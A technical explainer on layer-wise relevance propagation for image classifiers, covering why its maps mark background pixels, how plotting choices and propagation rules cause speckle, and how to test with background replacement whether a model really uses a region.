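# Why layer-wise relevance propagation marks irrelevant pixels, and how to judge its maps

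## How LRP turns a classifier's score into a pixel map

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It takes the network's score for one class on one image and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at every step, until each pixel has a share. The shares form a relevance map, with positive values for pixels that count for the class and negative values for those that count against it. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), both for neural networks and for the older bag-of-words classifiers, which describe an image by the typical local patterns it contains.

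People use LRP maps mostly to check a classifier whose test accuracy looks good. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. LRP is still used to find such errors, for instance in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). A map can only help with this if relevance on the background means something, but many maps are speckled or highlight the background for no obvious reason. The arithmetic behind the maps shows how this happens.

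### From pixels to logits

Most work on LRP for images concerns convolutional networks. These networks take an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer holds filters, which are small grids of weights. The first layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*). The network slides each filter across the image. At every position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, called the bias. Each filter thus produces a new grid, called a feature map, in which each value is the output of one neuron.

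Next, the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Pooling then shrinks the grid, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Later layers filter the feature maps the way the first layer filters the pixels, so a neuron near the top depends on a large part of the image.

The last layers compute one score per class, called a logit, before the network turns these scores into probabilities. In *Tutorial*, a worked implementation of LRP, Montavon (2016) runs a photograph of a castle through VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights that is a standard test case for LRP. The class "castle" gets the highest logit, 11.029, followed by "church" at 9.522 and "monastery" at 9.401. "Street sign" still reaches 7.102 because the photograph contains one.

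LRP starts from one of these logits and sets the others to zero. A map that starts from "castle" therefore accounts for that class's logit of 11.029 but not for its lead over "church", and a tower may well have positive relevance in the maps of both classes. Samek and colleagues suggest that when the network gets the class wrong, the true class can be a more useful starting point.

### The basic rule

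Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. The main constraint is conservation, which requires the relevance entering a layer to equal the relevance leaving it, bias terms included, so that the total at every layer equals the logit. Many ways of dividing a score satisfy this. In their own counterexample, they divide a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The shares add up correctly, but they all have the same sign, as if nothing in the image counted against the class. A map can therefore satisfy conservation exactly and still mislead about where the evidence lies.

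What fixes the map is the rule for dividing. The basic one, LRP-0, works with contributions. The contribution z_ij is the value of input i times its weight in neuron j, in other words what i added to j when the network processed the image. The relevance of i is then

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

where R_j is the relevance that neuron j in the layer above already holds. The fraction is the part that i had in everything that flowed into j. Neuron i takes that part of j's relevance, does the same with every other neuron it feeds, and adds up the results. The bias counts as one more input, with the constant value 1, so it has a place in the denominator and takes a share of its own.

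A neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and no bias has contributions of 2 and −1 and an output of 1. If this neuron is the logit, its relevance is also 1, and LRP assigns the inputs relevance of 2/1 × 1 = 2 and −1/1 × 1 = −1. These add up to 1, as conservation requires, but the first input's relevance is twice the neuron's. This follows from the rule whenever opposing contributions add up to a smaller total. Contributions of 10 and −9 would also give an output of 1, but the inputs would have relevance of 10 and −9.

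The same fraction determines the sign of the relevance. An input receives relevance with the same sign as the neuron's relevance if its contribution has the same sign as the neuron's total, and with the opposite sign if its contribution reduces the size of that total.

Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. A neuron that the ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing to the next layer and receives no relevance from it. In a max-pooling window, all the relevance usually goes to the input with the largest value. Montavon instead treats the window as an average in the backward pass, which spreads the relevance over its inputs. The equation above also applies to convolutional layers, but there each pixel lies under many filter positions and receives a share of relevance from each.

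In code, LRP processes each layer in four steps. It computes the total input of every upper neuron, divides the neuron's relevance by that total, sends the quotients back through the weights, and multiplies what arrives by the lower neuron's value. Producing the map takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. Because of the final multiplication, an input pixel with value zero gets zero relevance whatever its surroundings, so the map depends heavily on which colour zero represents (the question of the baseline).

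### Two layers by hand

The neuron above can be the output of a small network whose input is a row of three pixels with values 3, 1 and 2. Hidden neuron A subtracts the middle pixel from the left one, which gives 2. Hidden neuron B subtracts the middle pixel from the right one, which gives 1. The logit is A minus B, which is 1. As calculated above, A has a relevance of 2 and B has a relevance of −1.

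The contributions to A are 3 from the left pixel and −1 from the middle pixel, for a total of 2. The left pixel therefore gets 3/2 × 2 = 3, and the middle pixel gets −1/2 × 2 = −1. The contributions to B are 2 from the right pixel and −1 from the middle pixel, for a total of 1. The right pixel gets 2/1 × (−1) = −2, and the middle pixel gets −1/1 × (−1) = +1.

| Pixel | Value | Relevance through A | Relevance through B | Total |
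|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 3 | none | 3 |
| Middle | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right | 2 | none | −2 | −2 |

The three totals add up to the logit. The middle pixel receives positive relevance through B, although its weight there is negative, because it lowers the activation of B, which counts against the class. This is an ordinary way for a pixel to get positive relevance, and the pixel may show nothing that a person would recognise as part of the object. Through A the middle pixel receives an equal amount of negative relevance, so its total is zero. This is correct because the logit equals left minus right while both hidden neurons are active, so the middle pixel has no effect on it.

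Now suppose B has a bias of −1 instead of its connection to the middle pixel. B still computes 1 and the logit is still 1. The right pixel keeps its −2, but the +1 that used to go to the middle pixel now goes to the bias, which the map doesn't show. The pixels hold 3, −1 and −2, so the map sums to 0 even though the logit is 1.

In a real network, the biases can absorb nearly all of the logit. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, gave each neuron in VGG-16 its own bias node and tracked how the logit was distributed for 200 photographs. Under LRP-0, the bias nodes received 92% of it on average. In such a case, the pixels hold a large amount of positive relevance and nearly as much negative relevance, which leaves a small total.

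Software packages differ in how they treat the bias, which changes the map. Some descriptions of the basic rule, including that of Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, leave the bias out of the denominator. In the altered example, the right pixel would then supply all of B's counted input and get −1 instead of −2. The pixels would hold 3, −1 and −1, which again add up to the logit. Bach and colleagues mention another option, which is to redistribute the bias share to the inputs afterwards. In their linear example, each of V inputs gets an equal part, b/V, so even an input that contributes nothing gets some relevance. If a map shows a faint, even tint over an empty part of an image, the code's treatment of the bias is therefore worth checking first.

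### From numbers to a picture

LRP produces three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but the map shows each pixel as a single colour. Turning the numbers into a colour involves several decisions, and each can make the background look more or less relevant without changing the numbers.

The usual first step is to add up each pixel's values across the red, green and blue channels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that LRP allows this because its values carry a sign. For maps made from derivatives, they take a norm instead, which loses the sign. Suppose a background pixel has 0.6 in red, −0.5 in green and 0 in blue. The sum is 0.1, but the Euclidean norm is about 0.78 and the sum of absolute values is 1.1. Applying a script written for another kind of map to LRP can therefore make a nearly neutral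 pixel look strongly relevant.

Bach and colleagues then scale the map by dividing every value by the largest absolute value in it, which puts all values between −1 and 1. They warn that this assumes the image really contains the class. If it doesn't, scaling stretches weak scores that would otherwise pass for noise to full colour, so a map for a logit of 0.5 can look just as intense as a map for a logit of 11. To keep maps comparable, they use a common scale for a whole set of images.

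Dividing by the maximum can also hide smaller relevance values. If one pixel has a relevance of 50, the object's pixels have 5 and the background has 1, the background is scaled to 0.02 and looks blank. Many plots therefore clip the scale at a high percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't determine it. With the limit at 5, the background is scaled to 0.2 and has a clear tint, while the object appears at full colour. Both plots accurately preserve the five-to-one ratio of object to background, but the first makes both look unimportant.

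The colour scale needs a fixed point at zero. A common convention, used in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, centres the colour scale on zero and draws positive values in red and negative ones in blue. Bach and colleagues used a rainbow scale in some figures, with green for values near zero, and a reader who takes green to mean moderate relevance will misread most of the image. Worse, plotting software often stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest by default. If the lowest is −1 and the highest is 3, zero falls a quarter of the way up the scale, and pixels with no relevance take on a colour.

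A plot misleads most when it hides which values are negative. Suppose the relevance on a patch of wall alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, so that it sums to zero. If the plot shows only the positive values, every second pixel appears red and the wall appears to support the class with an average relevance of 0.5. If it shows absolute values, the average rises to 1. A sensible first plot therefore keeps both signs, uses a neutral colour for zero, sets the same limit on either side of zero, and prints that limit next to the image.

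### Speckle and smooth background

People still have two complaints about correctly plotted LRP maps, and often confuse them. The first is speckle, where the map looks like static and the sign changes from one pixel to the next, both on and off the object. The second is smooth positive relevance on the background, where a stretch of road or sky has an even red tint that no obvious part of the object explains.

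They have different causes. Speckle comes from opposing contributions that the basic rule keeps at full size, as in the neuron with 10 and −9. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that half of the relevance in the LRP-0 maps was negative, with signs alternating between neighbouring pixels. They also ran the network with the z+-rule, one of several later alternatives, which divides relevance among positive contributions only. Those maps had no negative values, and the bias nodes kept 16% of the logit. Because the network was the same in both runs, the alternation cannot simply reflect what the classifier looks for. This result comes from one network of an old design, but the arithmetic behind it is general. In 2015, Bach and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small number of images, where the variant closest to the basic rule gave the finest grain and the most negative relevance.

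A rule that assigns no negative relevance cannot produce speckle with alternating signs, but it can still put positive relevance on the background, with no negative values to cancel it. Adding up the raw values over a patch is a quick way to tell speckle from this smooth background tint. The positive and negative values in speckle largely cancel, as Gibaru and Nyiri report for their LRP-0 maps within patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while a smooth tint does not cancel.

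The tint may come from the propagation rule or the baseline, or it may be correct. In one of Bach and colleagues' examples, a tabby cat sits on a road, and the map marks both the cat's fur and the road surface beneath it, which has a similar colour and texture. They conclude that the network found evidence for "cat" in the road, and they note that a classifier which processes the whole image can draw on typical surroundings, such as sky in pictures of aeroplanes. That interpretation is plausible, but the map alone does not establish it. Testing whether the road raised the score for "cat" requires changing the road and computing the logit again.

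## First check whether the model uses the region

Someone who finds relevance on the road under a cat may call those pixels irrelevant because they lie outside the cat, because they don't affect the "cat" logit (the network would give the same score if the road were a lawn), or because they carry no information about the class (roads look the same in photographs with and without cats). A pixel can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and relevance on it is an error only if it has no effect on the logit.

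The copyright tag on horse photographs shows that a region can have some of these properties without the others. The last row of the table describes a suppressor pixel, which carries no information about the class by itself but helps a model cancel noise in other pixels.

| Pixel | On the object? | Affects the logit? | Informative about the class? | Should a map mark it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, in a model that relies on it | No | Yes | Yes, in that dataset | Yes |
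| Tag, in a model that ignores it | No | No | Yes, in that dataset | No |
| Horse's coat, in a model that reads only the tag | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Background pixel that serves to cancel noise | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on, so it concerns only a region's effect on the logit. In *Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) therefore prefer a standard for relevance maps that allows for predictions based on the background. Otherwise, they note, the problem becomes much like segmentation, the task of outlining objects.

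### Replacing the background and comparing logits

The direct check is to keep the object's pixels, replace the background pixels that the map marks as relevant, and run the network again. If replacing the road lowers the logit for "cat" from 10 to 7, the network was probably using the road. If the logit stays near 10 whatever replaces the road, the relevance more likely comes from the propagation rule, the baseline or the network's construction.

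Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, ran this check on the horse tag. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a convolutional network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local patterns in an image. They were compared by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the class above images without it. On horses the two scored almost the same, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

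In the LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs to test whether each model used the tag. The maps alone could not show this, partly because they used different propagation rules for the two models. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, so its score depended on the tag, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

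*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes an anomaly detector that learned to treat horses as anomalies. The detector itself produces a different kind of heatmap, which also marked the watermarks, along with the bars and fences around many of the horses.

Editing a feature out of a photograph is a better test than comparing photographs that happen to contain it with photographs that don't. Both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifiers seemed to do better on horse photographs with hurdles in them. But the hurdles mostly appear in photographs of a horse seen from the front in mid-jump, and the network's maps put relevance on the horses and the riders' knees and none on the hurdles. Removing the hurdle and keeping the horse would test directly whether the hurdle or the view of the horse made the difference.

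When a model relies on the background, the object itself can also get negative relevance. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water around them. Boats below the horizon had negative relevance in its maps because they covered the water. The classifier also predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on land.

Three complications affect how to read the change in the logit. The first is that the change need not equal the region's relevance. In the earlier three-pixel network, the left pixel has a relevance of 3. Setting it to zero switches hidden neuron A off, and the logit falls from 1 to −1, a drop of 2. Relevance divides up a single score, whereas replacement measures the difference between two scores, and the results differ when the replacement switches a ReLU on or off. The check can support the sign and rough size of the relevance but not its exact value.

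Two regions can also substitute for each other. Suppose a max-pooling window has inputs of 5 from the background and 4.9 from the object. The background input usually receives all the relevance, but replacing it lowers the output by only 0.1, because the object's input is then the maximum. A small change is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores a region. Replacing only the object, and then both regions, shows whether the background can support the class on its own.

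The remaining complication is that a background can decide the predicted class without affecting that class's logit. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that it may instead lower the logits of the losing classes. If replacing the sky in Montavon's castle photograph left the logit for "castle" at about 11 but raised "church" from 9.5 to 11.5, the prediction would change, although a faithful map for "castle" would show nothing on the sky. It is therefore worth recording all the logits. LRP can also start from the log-odds of the class,

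ln(P_c / (1 − P_c)) = ℓ_c − ln Σ_{k≠c} exp(ℓ_k)

where P_c is the probability the network gives class c and ℓ_c is its logit. With only two classes, this is simply the difference between their logits. A map that starts from this quantity can show the influence of the sky on "church".

### What to put in the background's place

A grey patch, the obvious fill, is itself an unusual input, because photographs seldom contain a large area of perfectly uniform colour with a sharp edge around the object. If the logit falls, the network may have lost evidence from the road, or it may be reacting to the patch. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender warn that networks behave very unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, where even a barely visible change can alter the decision.

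The error can go in either direction. A blue fill may count as sky and raise the score for "aeroplane". A plain fill around a carefully cut-out object sharpens its outline, which may make the object easier to recognise and hide any loss of background evidence.

Lapuschkin and colleagues dealt with this by trying several fills. Their network needed square images, so they had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this often produced smooth blue bands above and below the picture, and some of the LRP maps showed strong relevance on those bands. They found this pattern only when they grouped the maps automatically by similarity, a procedure they call Spectral Relevance Analysis. Inspecting the maps by eye had not revealed it.

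To find out whether the network really used the bands, they prepared the test photographs in six ways:

- repeating the border pixels, as before
- mirroring the picture into the empty area
- cropping the picture to a square, with no padding
- filling the area with sky blue taken from a test image
- filling it with a random uniform colour
- filling it with random noise

Every alternative to repeating the border lowered the score for "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that noise adds fine structure where the network usually receives a smooth border, so testing with noise alone would have overstated the original bands' contribution. Each of the other alternatives has side effects too. Mirroring can repeat clouds, and cropping enlarges whatever is in the middle. Because the side effects differ, the drop in score across all the alternatives is better evidence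 that the network uses the bands than any single drop. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network mostly recognised aeroplanes without the bands.

Reasonable fills for checking a single suspicious map are a blurred version of the region, mirrored content from elsewhere in the picture, the dataset's average colour, and backgrounds from a few other photographs. If grey lowers the logit by 3 and the other fills lower it by 0.1, the grey itself probably caused the drop. If all of them lower it by 2 or more, the region almost certainly matters. Applying the same fills to a background area of equal size but little relevance shows how much the logit changes from the editing alone. Perturbation curves extend this test to a whole dataset, and some localisation tests avoid the fill problem by using grids of images that the network processes separately.

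A generative model can also be used to find the edit. Delzer and Bender used one to alter photographs of faces until a classifier meant to detect smiles changed its output, while keeping the images close to realistic. In one example, the generator left the mouth unchanged and made a watermark in the corner more opaque, which was enough to change the output from "not smiling" to "smiling". This method avoids an obviously artificial patch, but it requires training a second model on suitable images.

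### Background relevance that was real

Delzer and Bender added that watermark themselves, so they knew how strongly it correlated with the class. They placed it in the lower right corner of portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In one version of the dataset, 98% of the smiling faces had a mostly opaque watermark and 98% of the other faces had a mostly transparent one. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 800 of these images.

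The network classified 94.0% of the validation images correctly, but those images had the same bias. On 19,400 test images with equal numbers of each combination of smile and watermark, its accuracy was 51.3%, about as good as guessing, and in the worst of the four groups it was 7.3%. In the LRP maps, bold watermarks had strong positive relevance for "smiling", sometimes with hardly any on the mouth. In one photograph of a face that wasn't smiling, the mouth counted for "not smiling" and the bold watermark counted against it. Someone who dismissed the relevance in the corner as noise would have missed the cause of the failure.

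To correct the network, Delzer and Bender generated more faces in which the watermark changed but the smile did not, kept the original labels, and retrained the last layer. They used a second classifier, trained on unbiased images, instead of a human expert for the labels. Retraining raised the average accuracy across the groups to 79.6% and the worst-group accuracy to 51.2%. The gain fits the diagnosis from the maps, although the extreme bias and small training set make this an unusually clear case.

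ISNet uses background relevance during training. If this relevance reflects what a network uses, then penalising it should make the network depend less on the background. ISNet is an ordinary classifier with an additional term in its loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = (1 − P) · L_C + P · L_LRP

L_C penalises wrong classifications, L_LRP penalises both positive and negative relevance in the background, and P sets the balance between them. During training, the program computes LRP maps and uses foreground masks to find the relevance in the background. The trained network runs without the maps or masks.

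A background can influence the decision by changing the logits of the losing classes, so the original ISNet computes a map for every class, which is slow when there are many classes. Bassi and colleagues tried to replace these maps with a single map that starts from all the logits at once. In such a map, positive relevance from one class can cancel negative relevance from another, making a background the network uses look neutral. One of their faster versions therefore adds a second map with the z+-rule, which prevents relevance from canceling.

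A network might learn to produce clean maps while still using the background, so the maps cannot be the only test. Bassi and colleagues added artificial background cues to MNIST (handwritten digits) and Stanford Dogs (dog photographs). They also trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where images of different diagnoses often come from different hospitals and the background can reveal the hospital. They report that their networks relied less on the background and did better than several competing models on test data from new sources, including X-rays from hospitals absent from the training data. Lowering background relevance therefore seems to have changed what the networks used.

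This success may depend on the propagation rule. ISNet uses the zB-rule in the first layer and the ε-rule in all others. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, which introduced ISNet, reports preliminary experiments in which penalising background relevance under the γ-rule or the αβ-rule gave no resistance to background cues. The training process could have caused this failure, but the result is still a reason not to treat a clean background under those rules as proof that the network doesn't use the background.

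### Pixels that only cancel noise

If a region consists of suppressor pixels, the check can confirm that the model uses it even though it contains no information about the class. In the smallest example, pixel 1 contains the signal plus noise, pixel 2 contains only the same noise, and the model subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1. The output is exactly the signal, so this is the best possible model for the task.

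With a signal of 1 and noise of −2, pixel 1 has the value −1 and pixel 2 has the value −2. Their contributions are −1 and +2, which add up to an output of 1. Under LRP-0 they are also the relevance values, so the informative pixel has negative relevance and the uninformative one has twice as much positive relevance. Other noise values give a different map for the same signal:

| Noise | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Output | Relevance of pixel 1 | Relevance of pixel 2 |
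|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +3 | −2 |

Replacing pixel 2 with zero in the first row lowers the output from 1 to −1, a drop of 2 that matches the pixel's relevance. The map is faithful, but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the signal is. Something similar could happen in photographs with uneven lighting. A wall beside an object shows how bright the light is, and a network could use it to correct the object's brightness even if the wall looks the same beside every class.

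Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues regard relevance on such pixels as a false positive. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) sets out the general case, in which the noise can differ in strength between pixels. If pixel 1 carries the signal at its original strength, its weight is 1. If the noise is three times as strong in pixel 1 as in pixel 2, the model must give pixel 2 a weight of −3 to cancel it. Even in a linear model, then, a pixel with no information can have three times the weight of the informative one.

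*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes the practical harm. People often check a model by whether the marked features agree with expert knowledge, so a doctor who sees relevance on healthy tissue might reject a sound model that uses the tissue only to correct for noise. Explanations that recommend changes to the input have a related problem, because changing a suppressor can alter the model's output without affecting the disease. For the same reason, relevance cannot answer questions about causes. The paper proposes that an important feature should have a statistical association with what the model predicts.

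The model does use pixel 2, because the pixel's weight is not zero and the output changes when its value changes. A map that left it out would also hide a real weakness. If a new camera produced separate noise in the two pixels, subtracting one from the other would add pixel 2's noise to the output instead of cancelling the noise in pixel 1. The relevance on pixel 2 is therefore correct and useful for someone who wants to know how the model might fail. The objection holds when someone reads the map as a guide to where the class is visible. LRP can't distinguish these readings, because it is computed from one image and the network's weights, without information about how pixels vary across the dataset.

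That information has to come from the data. One option is to train a separate classifier on the suspicious region alone. If it does clearly better than chance on new images, the region carries information about the class, as the horse tag would. If it does no better than chance, but replacing the region changes the original model's logit, the region may be a suppressor. This second conclusion is less certain, because the separate classifier may have failed to learn a difficult pattern.

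Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal that brings the training data into the explanation. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around the image in question. It then computes the approximation's output, ỹ, for the training images and measures how each pixel or patch x_i varies with it:

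a_i = Cov(x_i, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Training images closer to the one in question get more weight, and the constant λ stabilises the estimate. In the two-pixel example, the approximation is the model itself and ỹ is the signal. Pixel 2 varies independently of the signal, so its importance is zero, while pixel 1 has an importance of 1 if λ is zero. The method uses ỹ instead of the true label because an explanation based on the label would be of the task, not the model.

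Gjølbye and colleagues show that this can also work for a non-linear model. They combine two signals, s₁ and s₂, with noise d to form the inputs x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class depends on the sign of the product s₁s₂, and the model recovers this product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). With s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 1, the inputs are 2, 1 and 1, and the product's derivatives with respect to them are 2, 1 and −1. An explanation based on these derivatives therefore gives the suppressor x₃ the same absolute weight as the informative x₂. PatternLocal gives x₃ zero weight because the noise contributions to ỹ from the three inputs cancel (2 − 1 − 1 = 0).

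On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images in which the informative pixels are known, PatternLocal generally did better than the other explanation methods. In the hardest setting, where shapes move and rotate against correlated noise, it did no better than simple edge filters, which don't use the model. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method on images whose informative pixels were known, but in real photographs they are not. They name LRP as a method prone to marking suppressors but do not list it among the methods they compared, so we don't know how much, if at all, PatternLocal improves on an LRP map. PatternLocal also needs training images similar to the one being explained, with corresponding parts in the same place. Brain scans in a standard position can meet this requirement, but street photographs often don't, because the same patch may show a road in one image and a face in another.

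## Speckle from the basic rule and the ε-rule

If replacing a speckled region hardly changes the logit, the next thing to examine is the propagation rule. In networks of ReLU and max-pooling layers, the basic rule, LRP-0, gives the same map as gradient×input, a much simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel. The derivative measures how fast the logit changes when the pixel changes slightly. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues derived this equivalence in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016). It explains most of the speckle and casts doubt on a popular account of it.

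### Why LRP-0 equals gradient×input

Let a_j be the output of neuron j and g_j the derivative of the logit with respect to a_j. We will show that R_j = a_j · g_j for every neuron and pixel, starting at the logit and working down one layer at a time.

At the top, the relevance is the logit itself, and the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds for every neuron j in some layer, and let i be an input from the layer below. If j is active, the ReLU leaves its total unchanged. The denominator in LRP-0, which includes the bias, is therefore exactly a_j. The contribution z_ij is a_i · w_ij, where w_ij is the weight, so j passes on to i

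(a_i w_ij / a_j) · a_j g_j = a_i w_ij g_j

The output a_j cancels. If j is inactive, it passes on no relevance, and a tiny change in i doesn't reach the logit through j either. Adding up over the active neurons that i feeds gives

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij g_j = a_i · g_i

because, by the chain rule, the sum is the derivative of the logit with respect to a_i. In a max-pooling window, the largest input, which gets all the relevance, has a derivative of 1 with respect to the window's output, and the other inputs have a derivative of 0. The claim therefore holds below a pooling layer too, and so all the way down to the pixels.

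The three-pixel network from earlier confirms this. When both hidden neurons are active, its logit is the left pixel minus the right pixel, so the derivatives for the left, middle and right pixels are 1, 0 and −1. Multiplying them by the pixel values 3, 1 and 2 gives 3, 0 and −2, as in the table.

By the same argument, the relevance of each bias b_j is b_j times the derivative of the logit with respect to b_j. The formula doesn't guarantee that the pixels receive a large share of the logit, which is how the biases of VGG-16 could receive 92% of it.

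The equivalence also makes an implementation easy to test, since deep learning libraries compute derivatives automatically. If an LRP-0 map of a ReLU network differs from gradient×input, the code probably leaves the bias out of the denominator or spreads relevance over pooling windows, as Montavon's code does. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest another check, which is to set all biases to zero and see whether the input relevance adds up to the logit.

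### Why neighbouring pixels get opposite signs

A pixel's derivative is the sum of the effects of all routes from that pixel to the logit through active neurons. Each route's effect is the product of its weights. The weights can be positive or negative, so the products can be too, and adjacent pixels are multiplied by different weights in every filter.

Edge filters show the consequence most clearly, because they subtract the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other. Suppose a row of six pixels shows a slightly grainy wall, with values 10, 11, 10, 11, 10 and 11. A filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, which gives 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the logit is the sum of the remaining values, which is 3.

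Each active neuron has contributions of −10 and 11, which add up to 1, and a relevance of 1. The relevance map of the wall is therefore −10, 11, −10, 11, −10, 11. The signs alternate because the active neurons apply the filter's negative and positive weights to alternating pixels. The values add up to 3, but their absolute values add up to 63.

The positive and negative contributions over a patch largely cancel because the filter's weights add up to zero. On a perfectly uniform patch, they would cancel exactly. The wall is nearly uniform, so only the effect of the grain remains in the sum, and each pair of pixels has a total relevance of 1. The individual values are ten times larger because LRP measures each contribution from a pixel value of zero, although the filter responds only to differences in brightness.

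Setting the second pixel to zero would create a sharp edge with the third and raise the logit from 3 to 12, although the pixel's relevance is 11. The derivative of 1 is accurate only for small changes, such as raising the pixel from 11 to 11.5, which raises the logit by 0.5.

Deep networks repeat this mixing in every layer. Later layers combine many filters with weights of both signs, and the set of active neurons changes from one position to the next. Max-pooling adds further variation because it selects a single neuron in each window. The derivative can therefore change sharply between adjacent pixels even where the picture is smooth. Arras and colleagues refer to this as the noisy gradient problem, which other methods try to reduce by averaging over altered copies of the input.

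Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compared several such maps for Inception V3, a network that classifies photographs. The maps based on derivatives, including one from the ε-rule, varied more from pixel to pixel than maps made by covering parts of the image with a grey square. Only larger squares produced maps that concentrated on the main subject. A single pixel may be too small a unit for what most people want to learn from the map.

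### Are small denominators to blame?

A common explanation of speckle is that LRP-0 divides by very small numbers. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call this the main problem with the rule. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, which total 0.1. If its relevance is 1, LRP-0 passes 5/0.1 = 50 to one input and −4.9/0.1 = −49 to the other, so a barely active neuron gives its inputs relevance about 50 times its own in magnitude.

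But in a ReLU network under LRP-0, the proof above shows that the neuron's relevance is its output times g, the derivative of the logit with respect to that output, or 0.1g. The 0.1 in the denominator cancels the 0.1 in the relevance, so the neuron passes on 5g and −4.9g, and the small denominator doesn't make these values explode. A relevance of 1 would require a g of 10, and in that case the logit really is very sensitive to this neuron. The two large contributions of opposite sign remain, and they are enough to produce speckle.

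Gradient×input produces the same map without division, and Shrikumar and colleagues note that it therefore avoids the numerical instability. Division can still work well in practice. When Gibaru and Nyiri ran LRP-0 on VGG-16, the relevance of the pixels and biases summed to the logit to within about one part in a million.

This protection disappears if the denominator differs from the neuron's output. Suppose the neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.9 also has a bias of 0.9. Its output is then 1 and its relevance is g. A program that leaves the bias out of the denominator divides by 0.1 and passes on 50g and −49g.

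The LRP-0 formula in Nyiri and Gibaru's paper leaves out the bias in this way. They illustrate the problem with a small network trained on handwritten digits on uneven grey backgrounds, where LRP-0 gave poor maps. If their code follows the formula, small denominators may well have contributed to the noise. But they did not compare the maps with gradient×input, a comparison that would have separated this effect from the irregular derivatives.

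Some activation functions also lack the protection. Ancona and colleagues show that the ε-rule, with a negligible ε, replaces the derivative of each activation function f with the ratio f(z)/z, where z is the neuron's total. For an active ReLU neuron, both are 1. But the sigmoid is 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio becomes very large near zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. In their tests on handwritten digits, the rule failed to give meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and the relevance was concentrated on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspect this ratio is the reason. The tanh function is zero at z = 0, and its ratio never exceeds 1.

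For the GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU that many newer networks use, the ratio stays between 0 and 1, so the explosion doesn't occur. But LRP-0 is no longer equivalent to gradient×input. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with GELUs, Gibaru and Nyiri found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the two. Part of the difference came from the network's normalisation layers, which their version of LRP-0 treats as fixed.

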